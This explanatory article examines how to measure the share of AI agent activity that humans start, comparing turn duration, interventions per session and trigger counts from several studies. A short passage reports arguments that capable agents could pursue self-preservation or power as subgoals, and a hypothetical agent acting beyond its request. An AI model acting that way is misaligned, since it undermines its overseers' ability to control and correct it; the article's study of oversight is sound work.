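# Measuring How Much of an AI Deployment's Activity Humans Initiate

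## What does it mean to say that a human initiated an AI system's action?

Most people first used large language models, the systems behind chatbots, one request at a time, typing a question and getting text back. Developers now connect the same models to tools such as a file editor, a command line or an email account, so one request can set off a long chain of operations. Some of these systems also start work on a timer, without any request. Developers and researchers have therefore begun to measure how much of the activity people start. Their results depend on which of at least four meanings of "start" they use, because those meanings give different answers once a system does more than one thing per request.

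A model with tools is usually called an agent, but the word has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces its inconsistent use in computer science back to the 1970s and notes that even leading developers stress different properties. OpenAI describes systems that accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic describes systems in which the model directs its own process and tool use. Neither description specifies who initiates the work. For counting, the simpler definition in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) works better. It defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or messaging other agents. Researchers can look for tool use in a log, where independence is much harder to see.

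### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a developer notices that an online shop she maintains charges the wrong sales tax on some orders. She asks a coding agent to find the cause and fix it. Her message is a prompt, a human input that gives the system a task. The model responds with a structured instruction to use a particular tool, in this case to open the file that computes the tax. Ordinary software around the model carries out the instruction and adds the file's contents to the model's input. The model then produces its next output, which may call another tool, and the cycle repeats until an output calls no tool. Each use of a tool is one action, or tool call, the smallest unit that most studies count.

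In this story the agent opens three files and runs the shop's tests. One test fails because of a rounding mistake. The same mistake may occur elsewhere, so the agent starts a subagent, a second agent with the narrower job of searching the rest of the code. The subagent finds it in two more places. The main agent corrects all three and then stops to ask whether the developer also wants to recalculate old invoices. She says no. The agent runs the tests again, writes a short summary and stops.

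A turn is the agent's work from one human input until the agent stops or someone stops it. Anthropic times turns this way in its coding agent, Claude Code, from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The bug fix took two turns because the question about invoices ended the first one. The developer's prompt and her "no" both count as human inputs, as would an approval or an interruption. Both turns belong to one session, which is a connected series of turns between one user and one agent.

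A run is any continuous piece of agent work, whatever started it, and a trigger is the event that starts it. The subagent's search was a run but not a turn, because its trigger was an instruction from another agent. Other triggers could have started the same repair while the developer slept. She might have scheduled the tests for two in the morning, with an instruction for the agent to repair whatever failed. An outside event, such as a customer's complaint arriving in the shop's support queue, might also have started the repair, even though the customer gave the agent no instruction. Or she might have given the agent a heartbeat, a timer that wakes it at set intervals to decide whether to act. Unlike a schedule, which starts a task that someone has already chosen, a heartbeat only gives the agent an occasion to look for one.

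Even in the version where the developer typed the request, it directly caused few of the agent's actions. The agent ran the tests after reading the files, and it started the subagent after seeing which test failed. Her prompt led to every step, but each later step followed from it through more intermediate steps.

### Four levels at which to ask who started it

Someone who asks who started a single action, such as the edit in the story that corrects one line of the tax file, might be asking about any of four things. The first is the deployment, meaning who set the agent up, connected its tools, granted its permissions and wrote its standing instructions. The second is the trigger, the event that began this particular run. The third is the plan, and the fourth is the action itself, the choice to edit this file in this way at this moment.

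Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers a workable distinction between planning and execution decisions. Planning decisions cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions cover which files to change, what code to write, in which language, and which commands to run. Anthropic drew this distinction for interactive sessions, in which a user is present, but it also applies to scheduled work. Decisions correspond only loosely to single actions, since one execution decision, such as the choice of a programming language, can govern hundreds of tool calls. Here, "the agent chose" means only that the model's output settled the matter and no person's instruction did, and it implies nothing about intentions.

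The same one-line edit can come about in quite different ways.

| How the edit came about | Deployment | Trigger | Plan | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer dictates the new line and where it goes | Person | Prompt | Person | Person |
| She asks the agent to fix the tax error | Person | Prompt | Person sets the goal, agent the approach | Agent |
| A nightly job has a standing order to repair failing tests | Person | Schedule | Agent, within the standing order | Agent |
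| A heartbeat wakes an agent whose instructions are to keep the shop running well | Person | Timer | Agent | Agent |
| A subagent makes the edit during the developer's request | Person | Another agent | Mostly the main agent | Subagent |

All five rows show the same edit, in a deployment that a person set up. If "human-initiated" refers to the deployment, humans initiated all five edits, but if it refers to the action, they initiated only one. Shares of "human-initiated" activity are therefore hard to interpret or compare unless whoever reports them says which level they mean.

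The top row and the heartbeat row also fall near opposite ends of Anthropic's informal scale of autonomy. An agent with minimal autonomy does exactly what a human explicitly requested, while one with high autonomy decides both what to do and how to do it, with little or no human involvement. Anthropic treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped jointly by the model, the product's design and the user's habits of oversight, so the same model could be behind every row of the table.

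When subagents are involved, the word "user" may not refer to a person. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request for its services, human or AI. In its example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes it to a specialist agent. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot can be the specialist's user. By that definition, a log could truthfully record that a "user" started the subagent's search for rounding mistakes, although the developer never knew about the search. Tracing the search back to her prompt may be the right way to assign responsibility, but that doesn't make the search her idea.

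### Why safety arguments turn on it

Whether a human initiated an AI system's action matters because some writers on AI risk hold, roughly, that a system which acts only when asked is safer than one which starts activity itself. Several well-developed proposals come close to this claim, but each draws the line in a different place, and the differences affect what a measurement ought to capture.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 critique of a charity that worked on AI risk, Holden Karnofsky distinguished "tools" from "agents". His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. On his account, both tools and agents first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the data they have. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, whereas an agent executes the action.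 Karnofsky expected a very capable AI to be far safer in tool mode, because it would have no instruction to maximise anything and so no reason to mislead the user.

A human request can start either a tool or an agent. A driver who asks for directions and a passenger who tells a self-driving car where to go both initiate what follows, but only the driver carries out the action. By Karnofsky's distinction, the developer's coding program is an agent from its first edit, even though it did nothing until she prompted it.

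Karnofsky also expected the line between tool and agent to move. He suggested that people could gradually let a tool that needs fresh data collect more of it on its own, skipping particular steps of human review once it was clear that those steps worked as intended. Claude Code offers a similar choice. By default the user must approve each action before it is carried out, but a user can instead let the program approve its own actions automatically. That change moves the system a good way from Karnofsky's tool towards his agent. A measure based only on triggers would miss it, because the trigger is the same prompt in both cases.

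In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services that perform tasks under the guidance of concrete human goals. Agents are one class of product among these services, and progress does not depend on them. Much of the safety in this model comes from the bounds on each task, and a person need not start every one. Drexler distinguishes participating in a process from guiding and monitoring it, and he argues that people can guide and monitor AI research and development from outside its central loop. His model could therefore tolerate a very low share of human-started activity, provided that people keep control of the goals. He acknowledges that AI services also bring ample risks, and that the conditions for preventing agent-like behaviour from emerging among them need further study.

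In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue for AI systems with as little agency as possible. They define an agent as a system that observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals. How much agency a system has depends on the range of actions open to it, how goal-directed it is and how intelligent it is. They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions with probabilities instead of pursuing goals. It could help researchers, or estimate how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high.

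They argue that even an innocuous goal supplied by a person can lead a capable system to subgoals such as preserving itself or gaining power, because those help with almost any goal. Their case against agents therefore does not require an agent to start anything uninvited, since the request can be legitimate and the problem can arise in the plan. The bug fix has the same gap between request and plan, though there it is harmless. The developer asked for correct tax. The agent decided to search the whole codebase and start a helper, and it might have recalculated the old invoices without asking her.

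A system that waits for a request may still choose much of what follows. Bengio and colleagues describe how this could happen even with their Scientist AI, which is designed to be non-agentic. Someone could ask it what to do to reach a goal, act on the answer, feed the resulting observations back in and ask again. Repeated often enough, this turns the system into an agent, and they list it as a form of misuse that technical, security and legal measures must prevent. If a person types each question, every output has a human trigger, so a count of triggers would come to 100 per cent human.

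The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes a different objection, that people won't stay between the advice and the action for long. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double the speed of its decisions, and competitors will remove the overseer. People also check fewer of a system's answers as they come to trust it. The essay's best example is "advanced chess", in which humans play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players mostly picked among the program's suggestions, and eventually they did little beyond preparing openings in advance. People still set up the games, but they were initiating something close to a whole deployment rather than individual actions.

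Drexler disputes part of this, arguing that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems. Both arguments may be right. The argument from speed is strongest for single actions, which are numerous and which humans handle slowly. It is much weaker for choosing goals, which people do rarely and which takes them little time. If so, people would still set the goals and start the runs while AI systems took over most of the steps between the request and the result, and a count of who started each run would not reflect that change.

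An unrequested start is not in itself a sign of danger. A nightly backup runs without a prompt and does the same thing every time, while a single vague request to a capable agent with wide permissions can lead to a very wide range of actions. These writers worry about AI systems choosing goals or actions that nobody asked for, which overlaps with the question of who started a run but is not the same question.

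Current measures fall into three groups. The first measures the time or number of actions between one human input and the next. The second measures the share of activity that people start or visibly take part in, and the result depends on whether one counts runs, prompts or single actions. The third sorts conversations and sessions by how people use the system, so it comes closest to measuring who made the plan. For example, the label "directive" means that a person handed over a whole task with little further interaction.

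## How much time and how many steps pass between human inputs?

The simplest way to measure how far an agent works on its own is to see how long it runs between human inputs. Researchers measure that gap in minutes or actions, or they count the inputs. These measures need little more than a timestamped log, and nobody has to judge whose idea each step was, so developers can compute them for hundreds of thousands of sessions. But because the measures don't capture whose idea each step was, a figure can double while people keep as much say over the work as before.

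### The bug fix in numbers

In the developer's tax repair, using invented numbers, the agent worked for six minutes before it asked about the old invoices. In that time it opened three files, ran the tests, started the subagent and made three corrections, eight actions in all. The subagent made another eleven during its search. The developer was at lunch and typed her "no" 40 minutes later. The agent then ran the tests once more, wrote its summary and stopped within a minute. The session had 20 actions and two human inputs.

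| Measure | How to compute it | The bug fix |
|---|---|---|
| Turn duration | Time from when the agent starts until it stops | 6 minutes, then 1 minute |
| Actions per prompt | Actions ÷ messages from the user | 20 ÷ 2 = 10 |
| Interventions per session | Human inputs after the opening prompt | 1 |
| Index of independence | 1 − (interventions ÷ steps) | 1 − 1/20 = 0.95 |

All of these values depend on choices that analysts rarely report next to the result. If the analyst leaves out the subagent's work, actions per prompt falls from 10 to 4.5. If only messages that set a task count as prompts, the developer's "no" doesn't count and the figure rises from 10 to 20. Including the lunch break also changes the time between inputs, because her two inputs came 46 minutes apart but the agent worked for only six of those minutes.

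The definition of a "turn" also varies. Anthropic's turns last until the agent stops, for whatever reason. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a vendor's analysis of Claude Code use, defines a turn as a sequence of consecutive interactions "bounded by human input". Suppose a user approves each edit by hand during six minutes of work. If approvals count as human input, this is several short turns under the Jellyfish definition but may be a single six-minute turn under Anthropic's.

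Combining the two counts into the index in the last row loses information. An agent that needs 2 interventions in 40 steps scores 1 − 2/40 = 0.95, and so does one that needs 20 interventions in 400 steps, because both average one intervention per 20 steps. But the longer job took a person away from other work ten times as many times, and it may have been far harder. The index also makes large differences in independence look small. With *k* steps per intervention, it equals 1 − 1/*k*, so a tenfold increase from 100 to 1,000 steps per intervention raises the score only from 0.99 to 0.999.

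The average also hides how the interventions are spaced. If all 20 interventions in the long job come in its first 40 steps, the agent takes the remaining 360 without any, whereas no gap in the short job can exceed 40 steps. For someone worried about what an agent does while nobody intervenes, the longest gap matters more than the average one.

The score can drop below zero. If the developer had approved each of the 20 actions separately and an analyst had counted those approvals as interventions, the bug fix would score 1 − 21/20, or −0.05. Whether an approval shows initiative is a separate question, but anyone who publishes such an index has to state whether it counts approvals.

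### Turn length in Claude Code

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that the median turn in interactive Claude Code sessions lasted about 45 seconds. Over the preceding months, the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as stable.

The change was in the longest turns. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January. If a session has about four turns and the long ones are spread evenly, roughly one session in 250 contains a turn that long. The median and the 99.9th percentile are both correct for the same product in the same months, but quoting only one could suggest that Claude Code checks in every minute or that it works alone for most of an hour. The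 Decoder, an AI news site, reported the 45-second median as the time per "work step", although a single turn usually contains many steps.

Anthropic argues that the tail is the more revealing signal because the longest turns come from the most ambitious uses. The rise was smooth across model releases, whereas better models alone should have caused a jump at each launch. Anthropic therefore suspects that experienced users were also coming to trust the tool and giving it harder tasks, and that the product itself was improving. Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which would blur a jump but hardly hide one, so the smooth climb up to January is decent evidence that better models were not the only cause. The dip and rebound that followed fit this explanation less well. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, pointed out that the dip coincided with a sudden doubling of the user base and that the figure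 rebounded with the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model.

Growth in the user base can change the 99.9th percentile of turn length even if nobody changes how they work. Suppose experienced users produce a million turns a week, and 1,000 of those last more than 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If newcomers add another million turns, all short, the longest 0.1% is now 2,000 turns. Only half of those last more than 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile falls. Anthropic suggests something like this as one possible reason for the decline, since its user base doubled between January and mid-February. It also suggests that users may have returned from holiday and switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Newcomers may also explain the flat median, because they tend to give the agent less latitude. The median could therefore stay flat even if every individual user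 allowed longer turns over time.

Model speed also affects the time between human inputs. Anthropic sells a fast mode of Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. A 45-minute turn that consisted only of generating text would take 18 minutes in that mode, though the model would take the same actions. Real turns would shrink less, because fast mode doesn't speed up work such as running a test suite.

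Waiting, by contrast, can lengthen a turn without adding actions. Anthropic's definition doesn't include a request for approval among the events that end a turn. If the clock keeps running while the agent waits for the user to click, a distracted user produces a long turn. An agent that starts a two-hour computation and checks the result at the end would also have a very long turn, with perhaps three actions.

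Subagents distort turn duration the most. Suppose one agent working alone would finish a job in a 60-minute turn. If it instead divides the job evenly among six subagents running in parallel, the turn lasts about ten minutes, plus the time needed to hand out the pieces and combine the results. If five pieces take seven minutes each and one takes 25, the turn lasts about 25 minutes, because it can't end before the slowest subagent finishes. In all three cases, a person sent one prompt and the agents did an hour of work. Switching to subagents could therefore cut turn duration by nearly five-sixths without changing the activity per human input.

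Anthropic concedes most of this and calls turn duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy. Turn duration reflects the combined effect of how long users let Claude work, how hard their tasks are and how efficient the product is. It is reasonable to track for one product, but it gives little basis for comparing two products, or for concluding from a rise that the agent has taken over decisions.

### Actions between prompts

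Counting actions instead of minutes keeps model speed and idle time from affecting the measurement. Anthropic counted actions in its June 2026 study of about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, which about 235,000 people ran between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100.

Prompts from users with more expertise set off more actions. Claude rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check and who tended to correct whom. A prompt set off about five actions in typical novice sessions and about twelve in expert sessions. Some of this gap may arise because experts bring different work. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, the value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model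 family, each step up the scale went with 9 per cent more actions. Over four steps that compounds to about 41 per cent, well under half of the raw gap of 140 per cent. The remaining difference implies that long unattended stretches often follow from better instructions, so more actions per prompt does not have to mean that the person contributed less. Prompts set off more actions when Claude made most of the planning decisions (about 16) than when the user kept control of execution (about eight), so the count can also rise because the person decides less.

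Two features of the study limit how far its averages generalize. A model assigned the expertise ratings from transcripts, with partial checks against other data. Anthropic also left out non-interactive use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity. The figure of ten actions therefore covers only Claude Code use with somebody at the keyboard, and excludes the scheduled and scripted runs that probably go longest without human input.

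Actions also vary in how much work they do. One agent might rename 200 files one at a time, taking 200 actions, while another might write a short script and run it, taking two. Counting actions between human inputs would make the second agent look a hundred times less independent, even though it did the same job more efficiently.

How often people give input depends at least as much on the product as on the person. In a 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic compared the same kinds of output across products. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article in the Claude chat app or Cowork, one of Anthropic's agent products, took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. The median Claude Code session that produced a blog post had a single human prompt, though the requests were similar. Claude Code sessions run on the most capable models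 far more often, which might explain part of the difference. But the gap in autonomy, which a model rated from 1 to 5, was still 0.26 points when both products used Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-range model, compared with 0.37 points overall.

A person who gives one prompt instead of going 13 rounds may be much less involved in the writing itself, because each round is a chance to change the argument or the tone. But the one prompt may be long, and it may point the agent to a folder of existing notes, drafts and standing instructions. A count of inputs misses whatever the person decided before the session began.

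The main public figures on interventions per session are Anthropic's measurements of its own employees' Claude Code sessions. Between August and December 2025, the average fell from 5.4 to 3.3 human interventions per session, while the success rate on the employees' hardest tasks doubled. The rise in success makes it less likely that interventions fell because people had stopped checking. Still, employees of an AI company are unusual users, Claude itself judged which sessions were hard and which succeeded, and the averages are not adjusted for how much happened in a session. If employees had started breaking their work into shorter sessions, interventions per session would have fallen even if they stepped in just as often.

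Other organisations decide the number of steps in advance. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems that were in production or pilot use in 2025. It found that 68 per cent of these systems execute at most ten steps before a human intervenes. In 20 longer interviews, teams said they deliberately gave up some capability for control because reliability was their biggest problem. The resemblance to Anthropic's average of ten actions is a coincidence, because the ten-step ceiling is a limit that developers built into systems for banks, hospitals and offices, while Anthropic's figure is the average number of actions that followed a prompt in a coding tool that would often have gone on longer.

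Systems that took few steps between human inputs did not need a person present throughout. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had systems that could work asynchronously, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. A system can take ten steps in a minute overnight, and its result can then wait hours for a person. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through professional networks and events for agent developers, and they caution that their results aren't fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Their data also end in October 2025, so the 68 per cent figure better describes cautious early deployments than the current norm.

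### OpenAI's internal figures

The heaviest users on record are the AI companies' own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measured the total running time of coding agents across the company's research organisation. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, total agent time was below human time.

Adding up running time avoids the problem with parallel subagents, since six subagents working for ten minutes count as an hour if the log includes them. But the total does not show how much human input the agents received. An agent running around the clock logs three agent-workdays every 24 hours, so a ratio of 3.1 could describe a researcher who keeps three agents busy during office hours and answers their questions, or one who leaves a single agent running day and night. OpenAI's count of researchers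 running four or more agents at once suggests that much of the growth was parallel work, though the count includes subagents that the researcher never launched directly.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ...* (2026) reported a figure of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day from OpenAI's November 2026 update, 11 times the level in May. September's ratio of 3.1 was per workday of human labour. On a five-day week, 5.7 per calendar day is about eight per working day, so comparing 5.7 with 3.1 understates the growth if the two figures otherwise cover the same people and tools.

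Running time is a poor measure of how often people had to help. OpenAI used a classifier, an automated system that labels each session, to judge whether agents succeeded at what researchers asked and whether a person intervened. It grouped the tasks by how long a human would need for them. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one intervention. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The measure records only whether anyone intervened, so it doesn't distinguish one intervention from 20, or correcting a file path from rescuing the whole project.

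OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the November update, estimates the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention. Between March and October, that share rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks that take four to eight. These percentages can't be compared directly with September's, because November's are shares of all attempted tasks and September's are shares of successful ones. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks and succeed at 60, of which 35 needed no help. November's measure is then 35 per cent, while September's is 42 per cent, because 25 of the 60 successes involved an intervention. The November measure is more useful for judging independence, since successes that needed human steering don't raise it.

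Its weakness, which OpenAI acknowledges, is that researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. In the update, agents succeeded on their own in 79 per cent of assignments to monitor a training run, 35 per cent of assignments to launch one, and 25 per cent of assignments to write code for the systems that run finished models. If researchers had split their requests evenly between monitoring and that last kind of coding, the combined rate would be 52 per cent. If they then moved to four monitoring jobs for every coding job, it would be 68 per cent, even if the agents had not improved. OpenAI's September data showed that researchers had increasingly delegated monitoring, among other kinds of work, since January. If the same shift occurred among the two-to-four-hour tasks, it accounts for some of the rise from 23 to 46 per cent, but probably not all of it, since the rates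 rose in both groups of tasks.

People may also do substantial work after the agent stops. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. If a person reads the result the next morning and redoes half of it, a measure that stops at the end of the session may record no intervention. OpenAI's researchers also set the tasks throughout.

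### Why a time horizon is a different quantity

OpenAI's bands of two to four and four to eight hours describe how long the tasks would take a person. An agent might finish a "six-hour task" in 20 minutes. The most widely quoted figure of this type, the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, is also based on human working time. METR establishes how long skilled people need for each task in a set, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, as updated in May 2026, reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and METR warns that its current tasks can't give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

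In its February study, Anthropic compared METR's estimated horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with the 99.9th percentile of turn duration in Claude Code, which was about 42 minutes. Anthropic stressed that the figures aren't directly comparable. The METR figure measures task difficulty in an idealised setting, with no human interaction and no real consequences. The Claude Code figure measures elapsed time in real work, where Claude pauses to ask questions and users interrupt.

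Anthropic nevertheless concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The conclusion may well be right, but the gap between five hours and 42 minutes doesn't support it, because a model that does five human hours of work in 42 minutes would produce both figures. Better evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly between model releases, and that Anthropic's employees intervened less while succeeding more. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed chose to limit steps for the sake of reliability, which also fits the conclusion, although those teams might reply that their systems weren't reliable enough for more autonomy.

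### Robots and driverless cars

Roboticists had a version of this measure two decades ago that was better in one respect. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) proposed measuring a robot's neglect tolerance, or neglect time, which is how long it keeps performing above a set standard after its operator turns to something else. The paper combined this with the effort each interaction takes. If a robot can be left for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, it takes up a tenth of the operator's time, so she could in principle run ten of them.

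Turn duration doesn't include a standard of performance. If a coding agent misunderstands the tax rules in its third minute and works for another 40, its turn lasts 43 minutes but its neglect time is three minutes. When longer turns are used as evidence that an agent can be trusted to work alone, neglect time is the relevant measure, and finding it requires someone to judge the work as it progresses.

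That is harder to measure than elapsed time, and neglect time has its own problems. The result depends on the standard the analyst sets and on the surroundings, so a robot that can cross an empty field for an hour may need help every minute in a crowded corridor. The effort of an interaction is hard to observe because much of it is the operator remembering what the robot was doing. The estimate of ten robots also assumes that no two of them need the operator at once. A person supervising several coding agents has the same problem when three of them stop with questions in the same minute.

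California's rules for testing driverless cars on public roads required companies to report each year how many miles they had driven and how often the self-driving system disengaged, either because the technology failed or because the test driver had to take over for safety. Newspapers and investors could then rank the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

The ranking was never sound, because a company that tested on quiet suburban roads could drive further between disengagements than one that tested in central San Francisco, even with a worse system. Companies also decided for themselves which takeovers had been necessary for safety, and those that counted fewer as necessary reported fewer disengagements. The ranking gave companies a reason to avoid difficult routes, and it could make a cautious test driver's takeovers look like defects in the car.

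The number of interventions per session has the same weaknesses. It falls when the agent improves, but also when users pick easier tasks or stop watching. A self-driving car's test driver is paid to watch the road, but a coding agent's log doesn't show whether a user who didn't intervene for 40 minutes was reading every line or was away.

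## What share of an AI deployment's activity do humans start?

Measures of the gap between human inputs assume that a person gave the first one. A scheduled job has no such input, so analysts who want to include it have to measure the share of the deployment's activity that people started. That requires a unit to count, such as runs or actions, and a tracing rule, which sets how far back along the chain of causes the analyst looks for a person. Depending on these two choices, the same day's activity can yield almost any percentage.

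### One invented day

Suppose the developer with the online shop now uses her coding agent all day and also schedules some work for it. She sends it 20 prompts over five sessions, and each prompt leads to ten actions. During one session the agent also launches four subagents, which take 25 actions each. Six scheduled runs, such as the nightly tests and a morning check of the orders, take 50 actions each. The total is 200 + 100 + 300 = 600 actions.

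| Unit | Where the analyst looks for a person | Calculation | Human-started share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs, ignoring subagents | The trigger of the run | 20 ÷ 26 | 77% |
| Runs, including subagents | The immediate trigger of the run | 20 ÷ 30 | 67% |
| Actions | The original trigger, traced back through any subagent | 300 ÷ 600 | 50% |
| Actions | The immediate trigger of the run | 200 ÷ 600 | 33% |
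| Prompts and actions together | The source of each event | 20 ÷ 620 | 3% |
| Actions | Whoever set the system up | 600 ÷ 600 | 100% |

All six calculations are correct. The share of runs that the developer started falls from 77 to 67 per cent if the subagents' runs are counted as started by another agent, and rises from 77 to 80 per cent (24 of 30) if they are credited to her because her prompt led to them. If sessions are counted instead, and each scheduled run is its own session, she started five of 11, or 45 per cent.

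The drop from 77 to 50 per cent comes from the scheduled runs, which make up less than a quarter of the runs but account for half of the actions. Counting runs is more useful for finding out how often an agent starts work unasked, since each start is an occasion for it to pick a task. Someone worried about damage would learn more from counting actions, because damage happens through actions such as deleting a file or emailing a customer.

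The human shares of runs and actions can also change independently. If the developer's scheduled runs last twice as long, the human share of runs stays at 77 per cent while the share of actions falls to 33 per cent (300 of 900). If she instead adds a heartbeat that wakes the agent every half hour to check one thing, the day has 48 more runs and 48 more actions. The human share of runs then falls to 27 per cent (20 of 74), while the share of actions falls only from 50 to 46 per cent.

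The 100 per cent in the last row is useless as a measurement, because any system that a person set up would get the same figure, whatever it did afterwards.

### The same label for different things

Studies of real agent traffic also make these choices, and they don't always use the same terms in the same way. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two weeks of traffic on a platform for general-purpose agents at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. It calls a task "agent-triggered" if an automated process started it. A task started by a person is user-triggered, however long the agent continues alone.

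Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SMetric*, studied two hours of requests from a coding-agent product that runs on Alibaba's Bailian service. They also sort requests into user-triggered and agent-triggered, but they count any request the agent sends by itself as agent-triggered, even one sent a few seconds after a person's message. By that rule, agent-triggered requests dominate their data. By Ant Group's rule, much of the same traffic would probably be user-triggered, because coding-agent sessions typically start with a user's message.

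*TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding-agent logs, draws the line where Wang and colleagues do. It divides work into steps, each consisting of one model call and any tool calls that result. Only the first step after a user's message counts as user-initiated, and the rest are "tool-initiated". If an agent takes ten steps to do what a developer asked, 90 per cent of its steps are tool-initiated, and she could reasonably misread that figure as showing that the agent had been acting on its own.

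Under this rule, and in the 3 per cent row of the table, the share is just another way of expressing the number of actions per prompt. If each prompt leads to *k* actions, prompts make up 1/(*k* + 1) of all events. With ten actions per prompt that is 9 per cent, and with 30, as in the invented day as a whole, it is 3 per cent. *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of coding sessions from developers who opted in to logging, contains 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, so prompts are about 10 per cent of the combined total. The share will keep falling as agents take more actions per prompt.

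*Codified Context* (2026) gives unusually full counts for agent-assisted work on one complex codebase. Over 283 sessions there were 2,801 human prompts and 16,522 "autonomous agent turns", which include file exploration, tool calls and consultations between agents. Prompts made up 14.5 per cent of these interactions. The paper also estimates that each prompt produced about six autonomous turns. If each turn is traced back to its prompt, people started all of the work.

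### Anthropic's sample of tool calls

Anthropic's February study is the broadest attempt to detect human involvement. It randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other businesses use to connect their software to Claude. In 73 per cent of them, a human appeared to be in the loop in some way. Claude judged each call by reading it along with the conversation so far and the system prompt, which contains the customer's developers' standing instructions.

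A human can be in the loop without having started the work. For example, a scheduled run that pauses for someone's approval has a human in the loop, although nobody prompted it. The 73 per cent figure therefore isn't an estimate of the share of actions that people initiated.

The figure is probably too high even as a measure of human involvement. When Anthropic checked a selection of the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes labeled a call as having a human involved when there was none. Many transcripts contain the words of a person who isn't directing the AI. For example, a program may send Claude forum posts to moderate, and the people who wrote them may never know that an AI system read them.

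Scheduled runs can mislead a classifier in the same way. In the agent platform of Redpanda, a data infrastructure company, a schedule starts the agent by sending it a stored prompt as a user message, and the agent processes it like a chat. Unless something else in the transcript reveals the schedule, the run looks as if someone had just typed the request.

Anthropic treats its estimates as upper bounds because most of the errors are overestimates. If a fraction *p* of the "human involved" labels are right and a fraction *m* of the "no human" labels are wrong, the true share is 0.73*p* + 0.27*m*. With *m* close to zero, the true share can't be much above 73 per cent, and it would be about 66 per cent if one in ten of the "human involved" labels were wrong.

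The bound covers only human involvement that shows in a transcript. A customer's staff might review every result in another program before it takes effect, and Anthropic acknowledges that it wouldn't see those reviews. If such reviews are common, people could oversee more than 73 per cent of actions.

Human involvement also varied with task difficulty. It appeared in 87 per cent of calls on tasks of minimal complexity, such as editing a line of code, and in 67 per cent of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give the agent more independence. It can't check the second explanation on the API because it doesn't know how long each user has been using the system. Both explanations concern supervision during the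 work, so the gap is weak evidence that people *started* fewer of the complex tasks.

### Why sampling by action favours long runs

Anthropic sampled individual tool calls, so a sampled call was 100 times as likely to come from a run with 500 calls as from a run with five. For example, if a deployment had 100 runs of five calls each, all with a person at the keyboard, and one unattended run of 500 calls, people would have taken part in 99 per cent of the runs. A random sample of calls would put human involvement at about 50 per cent, because half of the calls came from the unattended run.

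That share describes actions, not how people typically use agents. Anthropic notes that deployments with many sequential calls, such as coding agents that repeatedly edit files, are overrepresented relative to those that finish in a few. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls in the sample but may account for a much smaller share of the deployments.

How the sampling affects the 73 per cent figure depends on which runs are long. If they are mostly the complex ones, where human involvement is less common, then people took part in more than 73 per cent of runs, other things being equal. Labelling errors would then push the figure above the true share of runs involving people, while the sampling would push it below, and the published percentages aren't enough to tell which effect is bigger.

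An analyst could correct for the sampling by weighting each action by one divided by the length of its run. In the invented day, each of the 300 scheduled actions would get a weight of 1/50, and the weights would add up to six, the number of scheduled runs. But this correction requires knowing which actions belong to the same run.

### Activity that the counts leave out

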